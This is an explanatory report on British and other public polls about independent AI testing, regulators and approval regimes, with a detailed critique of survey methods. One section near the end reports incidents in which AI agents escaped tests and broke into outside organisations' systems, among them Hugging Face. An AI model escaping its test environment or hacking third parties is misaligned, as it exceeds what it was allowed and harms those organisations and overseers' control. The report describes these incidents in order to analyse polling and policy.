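# Public support for independent AI testing and regulators in the UK, the EU and other countries

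## What the polls ask about, and how to read them

Pollsters in Britain, the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere have asked the public how governments should control artificial intelligence (AI). The systems in question include general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task. Some questions are about pre-release testing, which checks an AI model or product for dangerous abilities or failures before the public can use it. Others are about who should do the checking, or whether an independent regulator should have the power to stop a harmful system. An independent regulator is a public body with legal powers over AI, separate from companies and at arm's length from ministers.

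*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside checks on the most capable AI models as of December 2025. It found that developers took part by choice, that only a few did so, and that most outside testers had no more access to a model than an ordinary user has. A person who tells a pollster that AI needs "more testing" or "stronger regulation" could therefore have any of at least five arrangements in mind, and polls often don't distinguish between them.

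### Five ways to check a chatbot

Suppose a company called Tern plans to release a chatbot in March. Nobody has noticed that a persistent user can talk it into writing working code for breaking into a hospital's computers.

The lightest arrangement requires Tern to test the model itself. Its engineers test the chatbot, write up their findings and go ahead with the launch. This is stricter than self-regulation, in which companies set and check their own rules with no outside enforcement, because Tern would break the law by skipping the tests. But Tern still chooses the tests, and it wants to launch in March. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and point to the pressure on safety teams to sign off early. A company can also test for the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, describes an American drug firm that in 1937 checked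 a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it without testing whether it was poisonous. The medicine was toxic, and more than 100 people died.

A government institute could test the chatbot instead. Tern hands over the model some weeks before launch, and skilled public employees try to make it misbehave. They find the hospital code and tell Tern. Brundage and colleagues report that institutes in Britain and the United States have already found problems this way that developers fixed before release. But they doubt that governments can do most of the testing, since governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. An institute that can only test also can't block the launch, so Tern may fix the flaw, or it may launch on time and promise a fix later.

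Or Tern could hire a private auditor, much as it hires accountants to check its books. Brundage and colleagues favour this, provided that auditors see confidential material and that the state sets standards for them and punishes negligent audits. They admit that financial auditors failed to stop the fraud at Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed, and that auditors who depend on a few large clients have a reason to be lenient. Independent testing means testing by someone other than the developer, whether an institute or an auditor, so a respondent who approves of it has not chosen between the two.

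Under a fourth arrangement, Tern can launch without permission, but a regulator can later withdraw the product. In May a criminal uses the chatbot to shut down a hospital's appointments system, and the regulator orders Tern to take the chatbot offline. If it runs only on Tern's servers, the order can take effect within hours. But if Tern has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone may have a copy and the order comes too late. Officials could at least physically collect the 1937 medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, and the medicine still killed more than 100 people.

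Under the strictest arrangement, Tern may not launch until a regulator approves it. *Certified Safe* calls this approval regulation and defines it as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product without a regulator's explicit approval, given on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The United States treats new aircraft designs and new medicines this way. EU law requires its own pre-sale check, called conformity assessment, for high-risk AI systems. In Tern's case, the regulator reads the test results, asks for more, finds the hospital code and refuses approval. The flaw never reaches the public, but people may wait a long time for the chatbot. FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a drug, and at that pace a March launch would slip to the autumn or the new year. A poll question that mentions approval but not delay leaves out what opponents of approval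 care about most.

A country can combine these arrangements, for example by letting a regulator refuse approval based on a private auditor's report. They are still separate powers, and legislators treat them that way. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and the power to halt a system as four distinct gaps in British law. Readers of a poll can check who would run the tests and who, if anyone, could refuse the release.

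### Institutes that test by consent

AI safety and security institutes are government bodies whose technical staff test advanced AI models and develop better ways to test them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain founded the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally named the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Greenberg writes in *AI Security Institute Focuses on AI Measurements and Evaluations* that Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU belong to an international network of these institutes.

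The AISI can test a model only with its developer's consent. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The Trump administration then reversed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. If British law had required the tests, companies that complied with the White House's request would have had to risk a penalty in Britain or launch without Britain. Poll questions about "government testing" seldom make clear whether the testing is voluntary or required by law.

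### Three ways to put the question

In a support question, pollsters ask people whether they support or oppose a single measure. An invented example is "Would you support or oppose a law requiring AI companies to let a government body test new models before release?" The question mentions a benefit but no drawback, so a large majority in favour would be unsurprising. That result would be good evidence that few people object to the idea, but weak evidence of what they would give up for it.

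A trade-off question makes the respondent choose between two aims: "Which matters more to you: that new AI tools reach the public quickly, or that officials check them first, even if this takes six months?" The result depends on what the pollster sets against testing. This question could have mentioned a delay of two weeks instead of six months, or said "even if other countries get ahead". If 80% of people back testing in a support question and 55% choose it in a trade-off question, the two results can both be right without anyone having contradicted themselves.

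A tick-list question offers several measures at once: "Which of these, if any, should the government do about AI? Tick all that apply: label AI-made images; test new models before release; retrain workers; teach children about AI; none of these." A respondent who leaves a box empty may oppose that measure, or may equally have ticked two favourites and moved on.

Polls can find much higher support for a policy when they ask about it in a separate question than when they include it in a tick-list. Good Authority, a political science website, looked at an American survey that switched from a tick-list to separate questions between 2017 and 2019. Support for more border patrols rose from 46% to 67%, and support for legal status for undocumented immigrants rose from 54% to 64%. Some people may have changed their minds in those two years, but the two policies appeal to opposite political camps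 and both gained support, which suggests that the change in format also had an effect.

Firmer evidence comes from the polling company YouGov, which in 2023 showed half of a group of Americans a list of drinks and asked the other half about each drink separately. Of those who saw the list, 74% said they had tried wine, compared with 84% of those asked separately. For water, which everyone has drunk, the figures were 93% and 99%. The ranking of the drinks hardly changed. If answers about AI policy behave in the same way, a tick-list is a fair guide to which measures people like best, but not to how many people want each one. It would be a mistake to compare 40% from a tick-list with 75% from a question asking whether people support a particular measure.

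### Who answers

A probability panel is a survey panel whose members the pollster picked at random from the population. The research firm Verian runs one in Britain, drawing addresses from the Royal Mail's database, and only people living at those addresses can join. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes a December 2025 poll in which the firm invited 5,803 panel members and 1,427 (24%) replied. People who reply differ from those who don't. In this sample, 27% had not voted in the 2024 general election, but the share should have been 46%, so Verian weighted the results, counting each non-voter's answers for more and each voter's for less.

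People choose to join an opt-in panel, often for small rewards, and the pollster weights their answers to match the population. Opt-in polls are quicker and cheaper than polls of probability panels, but less accurate on average. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared official figures on 28 subjects with the answers of six samples of about 5,000 American adults each, all asked the same questions in 2021. The three probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the three opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30 the opt-in error averaged 11.2 points, which is a reason to be wary when an opt-in poll reports that young people think differently about AI.

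Much of the error in the opt-in samples came from people who make little effort to answer truthfully. About 8% of opt-in respondents answered "Yes" to at least ten of sixteen yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. People who say yes to everything will also say yes to AI testing, so they probably inflate the measured support for it.

Outright fraud can do similar damage. In 2026 YouGov admitted that fraudulent respondents had shifted the main result of a 2024 survey on British churchgoing by a few points. The survey had seemed to show a religious revival among the young, but Pew Research Center notes that the separate British Social Attitudes survey found none. YouGov says it has since cut the share of its UK panel members who fail its checks to under 1%. Other panels may do worse. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a talk by an American pollster, cites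 work by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 20% of cases on most of the panels they examined.

Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both random-sample and opt-in surveys, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer marks out the better survey. Pew's own comparison supports them on turnout at the 2020 US presidential election, which all three probability panels overstated by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within 3. This is presumably because people who agree to join a random panel are also more likely to vote. For most purposes here, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because an error of six points would not overturn an 80% majority. It could, however, reverse a result of 52% to 48%, or produce a trend where there is none.

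### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by luck. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and everyone selected replies, the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: over many repeats of the poll, about 95 in every 100 of the ranges drawn in this way would contain the true figure. With 2,000 people and 80% support, the sum is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 1.8 percentage points. The range therefore runs from roughly 78% to 82%.

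The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. If 200 of the 2,000 respondents are under 25 and 80% of them support the measure, the margin for that group is 5.5 points. The margin is also larger for a comparison between two polls. If two separate polls of 2,000 people each find support near 80%, a gap of less than about 2.5 points between them could be due to chance.

Weighting widens the margin further, because a few heavily counted people add less information than many lightly counted ones. If 2,000 weighted interviews provide only as much information as 1,200 unweighted ones, the 1.8 points become 2.3. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, says in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin does not apply to opt-in polls, since nobody knows what chance each person had of taking part. Firms still publish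 one for these polls, and YouGov gave about 3% for the opt-in samples in its drinks experiment. Such margins depend on modelling assumptions about what other samples would have looked like, as Pew Research Center explains in *Variability of survey estimates* (2018).

No formula measures the error that comes from a question's wording, its place in the questionnaire or the kind of person who joins a panel. AAPOR says that a poll has no measurable overall margin of error. These other errors can be much larger than the margin that pollsters publish. When the American immigration survey changed format, one answer jumped by 21 points, about twelve times the margin in the worked example.

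## The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute surveys in the UK

Some of the best-sampled evidence on what the British public wants done about AI comes from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that works on data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The first ran in November 2022, when hardly anyone had heard of ChatGPT, and the second two years later. Both were mostly about particular uses of AI, with some questions on regulation towards the end. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute ran a smaller poll on regulation alone, which is the source of the often-repeated figure that 89% support independent regulation.

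### Who took part

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute surveyed more than 4,000 adults in England, Scotland and Wales for *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). This was the first of their two surveys, and it covered 17 uses of AI, from unlocking a phone to autonomous weapons. The researchers split these uses between respondents, according to a talk on both surveys, also called *How do people feel about AI?*, by Modhvadia, one of the people who ran them.

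The Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the second survey, *How do people feel about AI?*, has the same title as the first. This time the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) interviewed members of its probability panel, whom it had recruited through random-sample studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024 it invited 5,650 panel members, and 3,513 took part, including 222 who answered by telephone because they don't use the internet or preferred to talk. The response rate was 62%, compared with 24% for the Verian poll of December 2025. However, the 62% is a share of people who had already answered one survey and agreed to answer more, so it excludes those who turned NatCen down at the start.

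The researchers oversampled groups that surveys tend to miss, meaning they invited extra people from those groups, then weighted the answers to match the population. The final sample included 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with few digital skills, 433 Asian or British Asian people and 198 Black or Black British people. The institutes had wanted at least 380 people in each of the two ethnic groups. They considered nine survey firms before choosing NatCen, but even NatCen had only 353 Black panel members, and it invited all of them.

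Only 73 of the 3,513 respondents were aged 18 to 24, the smallest age group in the sample. A figure near 50% for that group therefore has a margin of error of more than 11 points, even before weighting.

All the respondents read a short definition of AI and then considered eight uses of it, including driverless cars, cancer scans, welfare assessments and chatbots. For each use, they ticked possible benefits and dangers from a list. For police facial recognition, for example, the benefits included finding missing people faster, and the dangers included accusing innocent people. The questions about rules and regulators came afterwards, when the respondents had thought about AI for longer than people in most polls but had also just read eight lists of possible dangers.

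### Laws and comfort

When asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% of respondents chose laws and regulations, up from 62% in the first survey.

Respondents ticked options from a list of eight, which Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) give in their chapter on the same survey in *BSA 42*, the 42nd British Social Attitudes report. The most popular option was laws "that prohibit certain uses of technologies" and also guide the use of AI in general. Respondents also chose a way to appeal to a human against an AI's decision (65%) and information on how an AI had reached a decision (61%). None of the eight options mentioned testing a system before its release, although one was regular checks for discrimination.

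The option closest to an official check, "assurance that the AI has been deemed acceptable by a government regulator", was less popular than laws. Sippy and colleagues compared four groups of respondents by political outlook, and 54% to 58% of each group chose the regulator option, while 67% to 77% chose laws. The laws option is broader, since it covers both bans and guidance, which may fully explain the gap. Some people may also distrust a government regulator's assurance, which would fit the distrust of government that the Ada Lovelace Institute measured a year later.

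The 72% is the share of people who said laws would reassure them about AI, not the share who support such laws. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* wrongly treats it as the second, saying that seven in ten adults "support laws regulating AI use". Someone who is already relaxed about AI might leave the box empty but have no objection to a law, and another person might tick it and still think that a law would cost too much.

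In *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the second survey, its associate director Octavia Field Reid argues that a lack of public trust is the greatest barrier to realising AI's potential. The survey gives this only limited support. The UK has no general AI law, and 47% of the public said that chatbots such as ChatGPT concerned them, yet two in five respondents had already used one, so people evidently use AI tools that worry them.

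### Did demand for laws really rise?

The rise from 62% to 72% is too large to be due to chance, which would seldom produce a gap of more than about two points with samples of this size, or perhaps three after weighting. But the Ada Lovelace Institute gives several reasons for treating its comparisons between the two surveys as "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time".

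The second survey added Northern Ireland, but this can't explain much of the difference between the surveys, because Northern Ireland supplied only about 4% of the sample. Even if everyone there had chosen the laws option, the figure for the rest of the UK would still be about 71%. The effect of the oversampling is harder to assess. Weighting should correct for it, but only to the extent that the extra respondents resemble the people they represent. The institutes also questioned different people each time, so nobody can tell how many individuals changed their minds.

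The questionnaire changed too. The second survey dropped most of the original 17 uses and added two kinds of chatbot, so people had different examples in mind when they reached the question about comfort. Respondents may also have ticked more boxes overall in 2024. The share who ticked a concern about police facial recognition gathering and sharing personal information rose from 38% to 56%, and the share who ticked one about the safety of personal data in welfare assessments rose from 19% to 33%.

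The researchers also asked how concerned people were about each use of AI, on a scale from "very" to "not at all", so respondents could not inflate the result by ticking extra boxes. Concern about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44% to 59%, while views of the benefits of most uses hardly changed. The public probably did become more worried between 2022 and 2024, which would fit with a greater wish for laws, but it is unclear whether that wish grew by ten points or by five.

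### Who should be responsible

In the second survey, 58% of respondents said an independent regulator should be most responsible for making sure that AI is used safely, and the same share said the companies developing AI should be.

The report's summary is badly worded where it says that 58% of people believe "both an independent regulator and AI companies" should be responsible, because this implies that the same people chose both. The two 58% figures are for separate answers, and respondents could evidently name more than one body, since the shares add up to well over 100%. The share who chose both could be anywhere from 16% (58 + 58 − 100) to 58%, and the summary's wording is true only if it was 58%.

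People aged 18 to 44 chose companies more often than a regulator, and people over 55 did the reverse, as in the first survey. NatCen's description of the younger group as leaning towards "company-led oversight" is stronger than the question supports. Someone may hold a company responsible for its chatbot and still want an inspector to check its work, rather than let the company set its own rules.

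Responses also differed somewhat by nation. In Northern Ireland 48% chose an independent oversight committee with citizen involvement, compared with 30% in England. In Wales only 50% named the companies. But the samples were just 156 people in Northern Ireland and 165 in Wales, giving margins of error of about eight points, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

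### Four powers

A more direct question asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to have each of four powers over AI:

- to stop the use of a product that causes harm
- to monitor the risks of AI systems actively
- to develop safety standards
- to obtain safety information from developers

The institutes chose these powers because a future British AI bill might contain them. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that 88% of respondents thought it important for government or regulators to be able to stop a product, and that more than 75% called the powers "very important". Few people answered "don't know".

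The report describes the power to stop a product in two ways. In its list of powers, officials may act if a product "causes harm", but where it reports the 88% figure, they may act if someone deems the product "to pose a risk of serious harm to the public". The first version would let officials act against Tern in May, after the attack on the hospital, while the second might let them act before the March launch, as soon as a tester finds the dangerous code. A respondent could reasonably support one version and not the other.

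None of the four options would let a regulator refuse permission in advance. The last comes closest to pre-release testing, because a regulator that can demand a developer's safety data can at least see what the developer's tests found, though it couldn't run its own. The question therefore provides good evidence that people want someone outside the company to have real authority, but little evidence about whether they want that authority to begin before launch.

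Respondents were also not told about cost. The only obvious reason to call the power to stop a harmful product unimportant is distrust of the people who would use it.

The second survey did include one question about a real trade-off, though on a different subject. The researchers told respondents that AI can sometimes make faster and more accurate decisions than people, but that it may not be possible to explain those decisions. Only 8% said that accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 62% wanted an explanation every time. On this point at least, many people will accept less accurate AI if somebody can hold it to account.

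### Political outlook

Sippy and colleagues expected people's views on regulation to depend on their politics. Left-wing people generally want more state intervention than right-wing people, and some American studies have found that conservatives see AI as risky but still oppose regulating it.

To test this, they used two standard scales from the British Social Attitudes survey. One runs from left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian, where authoritarians are people who put security and social order first. On each scale, they compared the third of respondents at one end with the third at the other, about 1,080 people in each group.

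| What would make people more comfortable | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| A government regulator's assurance | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

Large majorities across the political spectrum chose laws. The gap between left and right was six percentage points, much smaller than their disagreements over how the state should use AI. On police facial recognition, 63% of the left-wing group worried about false accusations, compared with 45% of the right-wing group. The right-wing group was also much more positive about AI in welfare assessments.

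The ten-point gap between libertarians and authoritarians is well outside the margin of error, so it is less trivial than Sippy and colleagues suggest when they call such differences marginal. Unexpectedly, the libertarians were keener on laws. They were also more worried about discrimination by facial recognition, so they may have been thinking of laws that restrain the police and the welfare office rather than business.

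Sippy and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with an answer when the others stay the same. Digital skills and income stood out. The odds of choosing laws (the number who chose them divided by the number who didn't) were about 70% higher for people with basic digital skills than for those without. They were also nearly 70% higher for people whose household income, adjusted for household size, was above £1,500 a month. Each step towards the authoritarian end of the scale was associated with about 19% lower odds, and each step to the right with about 11% lower odds.

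Sippy and colleagues conclude from this that income and digital skills are stronger predictors than politics. That is roughly right, but the comparison slightly overstates the importance of income and skills. Basic digital skills are a yes-or-no measure, while people can be several steps apart on the political scale, and the effects of those steps add up.

People on low incomes were more concerned about AI than richer people, but they were less likely to say that laws would reassure them. They may doubt that laws would protect people like them. Or they may select fewer options whatever the question, since they were also less likely to choose the regulator's assurance.

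### The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 poll

The late 2025 poll asked 1,928 adults across the UK sharper questions. Its results came out a day after the technology minister in effect dismissed a general AI bill, as Hersey (2025) reported in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants such a law, and its associate director, Imogen Parker, used the poll to argue that AI should be "safe before sale". Her article *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) gives the fullest account of the questions. She calls the poll nationally representative, a term pollsters use for both probability and opt-in panels.

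| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| No roll-out of AI products until they are proved safe, even if this is slower | 89% agree |
| Restricting or banning some uses on ethical or social grounds, despite an economic benefit | almost three-quarters agree |
| Keeping up with other countries on AI, even with lighter rules | 38% agree |
| Power for government or regulators to halt tools found to cause harm | 89% in favour |
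| Power for government or regulators to remove harmful tools from public access | 85% in favour |
| Mandatory safety testing | 82% in favour |
| Independent regulation of AI | 89% call it important, 1% "not at all" important |

The 89% for a power to halt a harmful tool is almost identical to the 88% who thought a similar power important in 2024. The results came from different samples a year apart, so neither is likely to be a fluke.

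Support for mandatory safety testing was slightly lower, at 82%. This is the poll's most useful figure on pre-release testing, but also one of the vaguest. "Mandatory" rules out only a voluntary scheme, in which companies may decline to test at all. A testing law could still leave the tests to the developer's own engineers, or give them to a government institute or a private auditor.

Some respondents agree with every statement, but the 38% support for lighter rules suggests that they didn't dominate the sample, since they would have agreed with that too. The other 62% did not necessarily disagree, as some may have had no view. Parker reports that less than a quarter disagreed that the government should put British AI companies first, even if that meant doing without more powerful foreign products, but she leaves out how many agreed.

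### Two versions of one figure

Sources report the 89% figure for independent regulation in two ways. CIR Magazine, in *Public support independent AI regulation*, reported 89% support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". The same phrase appears in the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, which the website Mr Branding republished as *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025). Parker writes that 89% "say it's important that AI is regulated independently".

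The first claim is about a particular kind of public body with the power to punish, while the second is about a principle that a person could hold without wanting a new body, for instance because the existing regulators of medicines and broadcasting seem good enough. Parker's version is probably closer to what people answered, because she also reports that 1% chose the bottom of the scale, "not at all". The press release may have merged two results, since the share who wanted a power to halt harmful tools was also 89%. Until someone shows that the question mentioned enforcement, it is safer to quote the figure as the share who think independent regulation is important.

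Calling this important is a modest commitment, because respondents did not have to give anything up for it or rank it against other goals. In the same poll, 91% thought it important that AI should treat people fairly, and when nine in ten people call everything important, we can't tell from their answers what they would put first. It is also unclear what respondents took "independently" to mean. The regulator could be independent of companies, of ministers or of both, and some people might count an auditor paid by Tern as independent.

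The result still shows that few British people think AI companies should regulate themselves or that regulation would stifle a promising industry. The question gave respondents an easy way to express either view, and almost nobody did.

### What "proved safe" means

The strongest statement in the poll called for companies to hold back AI products and services until someone has proved them safe, "even if this slows things down". Including this drawback makes the result more informative than a plain support question would be, and 89% is a very large majority for a proposal with a stated drawback.

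But the respondents had to decide for themselves what would count as proof, so people who agreed with the statement could want very different laws. If Tern's engineers tested the chatbot for six weeks and found nothing wrong, some people would call that proof. Others would want a government tester to look for faults as well, or a regulator to approve the product, as one does for a new medicine. A strict reader might demand proof that nothing can go wrong. No chatbot could meet that standard, because testers can find dangers but can't show that none are left.

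The question is just as vague about the delay. "Slows things down" might mean a fortnight or two years, and "AI products and services" covers everything from a spam filter to the most capable chatbot. People may have pictured waiting for something they didn't much want. A harder question would have named something they did want. In the 2024 survey, 86% thought it beneficial to use AI to assess the risk of cancer from a scan, and 85% picked earlier detection as an advantage. If the pollster had asked whether hospitals should wait an extra year for such a tool while a regulator checked it, the majority for waiting might well have been smaller. It might also have been just as large, since people are used to waiting for medicines.

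Some of the agreement in the poll may be weakly held. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% of the sample agreed both that AI should wait until it is proved safe and that Britain should keep up with other countries even if this means lighter rules (89 + 38 − 100). That is about seven in ten of those who accepted lighter rules. Many of these people probably like safety, don't want Britain to fall behind, and have never had to choose between the two, though someone could consistently want strict safety tests and fewer rules about everything else.

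Otherwise, the answers favour safety whether the statement sets it against speed, national competition or economic gain. The poll shows little support for lowering safety standards to release AI products faster. It does not measure support for setting up a licensing authority.

### Distrust of government and companies

According to the press release, 59% of people do not trust the government, 51% do not trust large technology companies to act in the public's interest, and 69% do not trust social media companies. Parker quotes the 51% as covering large technology companies "including social media companies", but the press release's version makes more sense because the separate figure for social media companies is much higher.

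Opinion on technology companies is close to evenly split, with 44% of people trusting them, according to the headline on Mr Branding. More people distrust the government than distrust these companies. In another question, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulates AI.

In the 2024 survey, half of respondents said that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt that they did. Most respondents (83%) were concerned about public bodies sharing people's data with private companies to train AI systems.

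People who trust neither the company that makes a product nor the ministers who might police it have an obvious reason to want a body independent of both, which helps to explain why the word "independent" attracts so much support. But the questions about powers, in both 2024 and 2025, grouped "government or regulators" together. The answers therefore don't distinguish people who would let a minister switch off a chatbot from those who would trust only a regulator free from ministers' influence.

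The distinction matters for tests by the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI). People who think ministers are too close to technology companies might not consider those tests independent. However, in a YouGov poll commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 74% supported making the AISI a regulator (*2025 Poll Results*, 2025).

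## YouGov and other British polls on testing and the AI Security Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 finding that 82% wanted mandatory safety testing didn't specify who would run the tests. An earlier poll did. In January 2025, YouGov questioned 2,344 UK adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI, and 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the AISI. In August 2026, after AI systems had broken into other companies' computers, YouGov ran a poll of its own in which only 42% backed independent auditing before deployment. The two YouGov polls asked about different things in different ways, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean that support for outside checks halved.

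### The ControlAI poll

YouGov ran the survey online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent all UK adults. The table lists the measures in roughly ControlAI's wording.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced AI models by the AISI | 82% |
| Legal frameworks that hold companies accountable for AI-related harms | 82% |
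| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| A ban on AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Giving the AISI the role of a regulator | 74% |
| A licensing regime | 71% |
| A ban on AI that could repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
| A ban on AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |

Support varies by 27 points between measures, so most respondents were not simply agreeing with everything, though a few may have been. In Pew Research Center's opt-in samples, about 8% of respondents said yes indiscriminately. If the same share of this sample had supported every measure, support for AISI testing among everyone else would be 80% (74 out of 92), close to the overall figure of 82%.

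A bigger limitation is that ControlAI's summary gives only the share in favour of each measure. The 18% who did not support AISI testing might be firm opponents or mostly people with no opinion, and the difference would matter to a minister considering a testing law.

ControlAI was also campaigning for regulation. It released the results through TIME magazine, alongside a statement in which 16 British lawmakers called for laws on "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems that could become far smarter than humans. Many of the measures in the poll were its own proposals. A sponsor chooses which measures to ask about, and an opponent of regulation would also have asked about delay and cost, though this doesn't make the fieldwork unreliable.

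The summary mentions one comparison between alternatives, in which respondents preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the "current unregulated approach". If the question used similar words, it gave one option a worthy purpose and the other an obvious fault. A fairer version would have mentioned what people might lose under the framework, such as early access to new products.

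### Proof of safety and licensing

ControlAI and Perrigo (2025) describe the most popular measure differently. ControlAI calls it a "safety regime for AI development", which is vague. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Perrigo's description is probably closer to the poll question, since a reporter with early access to the results would have had little reason to invent such a specific duty.

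If so, the result matches the Ada Lovelace Institute's later finding that 89% wanted AI products to wait until they are "proved to be safe". A gap of two points between separate samples of about 2,000 people could easily be chance. Support was no lower even though the later question included a vague warning that waiting might slow things down, which suggests that such a warning deters few people.

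Support for a licensing regime was lower, at 71%, than the 87% who wanted developers to prove safety before release. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of the sample wanted proof of safety but did not support licensing.

It is hard to require proof of safety before launch without creating something like a licence. Suppose the law says that Tern, the imaginary company with the dangerous chatbot, must prove its product safe before launching it. Somebody has to decide whether the proof is good enough. If Tern decides, the law adds little to self-regulation. If an official decides and can say no, Tern needs that official's permission to launch, which is effectively a licence.

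Some of those respondents may have understood the licence differently, for example as a permit to develop AI at all. Others probably liked the aim more than the bureaucracy needed to achieve it. Either way, 71% is still a large majority, and it is a better guide than 87% to how many people would accept approval regulation, the strictest of the arrangements for checking AI, because an authority can refuse a licence.

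### What people could have known about the AISI

The AISI was 14 months old when YouGov asked about it, and it dealt with AI developers rather than the public, so few respondents can have known much about its work. Their answers must have depended heavily on the institute's name and on how the question described it.

When the poll was taken, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was still called the AI Safety Institute, a name that suits a body testing whether AI is safe. The government changed the name the following month. The new name may make people think of intelligence agencies and the military, so a poll today could find higher or lower support. A pollster could check by asking half the sample about the AISI and the other half about "a government body". If both halves gave the same answer, the 82% would reflect support for government testing in general.

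Respondents may also have misunderstood the existing law. As Perrigo explains, the AISI already tested companies' models before release, but it could not force a company to change a model or rule that one was too dangerous to release. Someone who had vaguely heard about those tests might have assumed they were compulsory and thought they were supporting existing policy.

Mandatory testing alone would not let the AISI block a launch. Making it a regulator, which 74% supported, could give it that power. At least 8% of the sample therefore wanted the AISI to test models but did not support making it a regulator, although some of them may have been unsure what a regulator would do.

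Perrigo describes the 74% as support for a pledge that the Labour Party made before the 2024 election. If the question mentioned Labour, some people will have answered according to what they thought of the party, so the figure could overstate or understate support for the policy itself.

The 74% figure also doesn't measure support for a strictly independent regulator, because the AISI is part of government and ministers would still control it unless a new law changed that. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 poll, 59% said they did not trust the government. If that share was the same in January 2025, at least 41% of the public (82 + 59 − 100) did not trust the government but wanted one of its institutes to test AI.

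Some of these people may not have realised that the AISI was part of the government. Others may have had a low opinion of ministers but a lower one of the companies, and so preferred the government's testers to a company's own. Only 9% of ControlAI's respondents trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation.

### The break-ins and YouGov's August 2026 poll

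In July 2026 news broke that an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three outside organisations during internal tests, and Meta confirmed a similar incident at another company, according to *Brits fear AI is slipping out of human control* (Koopman, 2026).

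YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible for incidents like these, and 56% said the company that built and deployed the AI system. Another 14% blamed the individual researchers or engineers, 8% government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had broken into, while 14% didn't know. Age made little difference to how many people blamed the AI company, but 21% of those over 65 blamed individual staff, compared with 10% to 14% of younger groups.

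YouGov also asked which rules should be in place to prevent such incidents:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Legal liability for companies whose AI causes damage | 64% |
| Stricter government regulation of AI testing practices | 61% |
| Independent third-party auditing before deployment | 42% |
| Industry self-regulation and voluntary codes of conduct | 24% |

Hardly anyone blamed the government for the break-ins, but three in five people wanted it to regulate testing more strictly. These answers are compatible, since people can blame others for the break-ins and still want the government to help prevent them.

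YouGov concludes that the public prefers external enforcement to self-regulation. That is fair, though some of the 24% who chose self-regulation may have wanted a voluntary code as well as legal liability. The shares add up to 191%, so people could evidently give more than one answer.

### Why 82% and 42% can both be right

Both polls came from YouGov, so a difference between survey firms can't explain the gap. Question format probably explains a good part of it. The total of 191% means that people backed just under two of the four measures on average, as you would expect from a tick-list. Four separate support questions could in theory give the same total, but 82% wanted to hold companies legally accountable for harm in January 2025, and it would be very strange if only 64% wanted to make them liable for damage in August 2026, just after AI systems had broken into real companies. It is far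 more likely that the later poll used a tick-list, and that many people who would have said yes to a separate question on liability didn't tick it.

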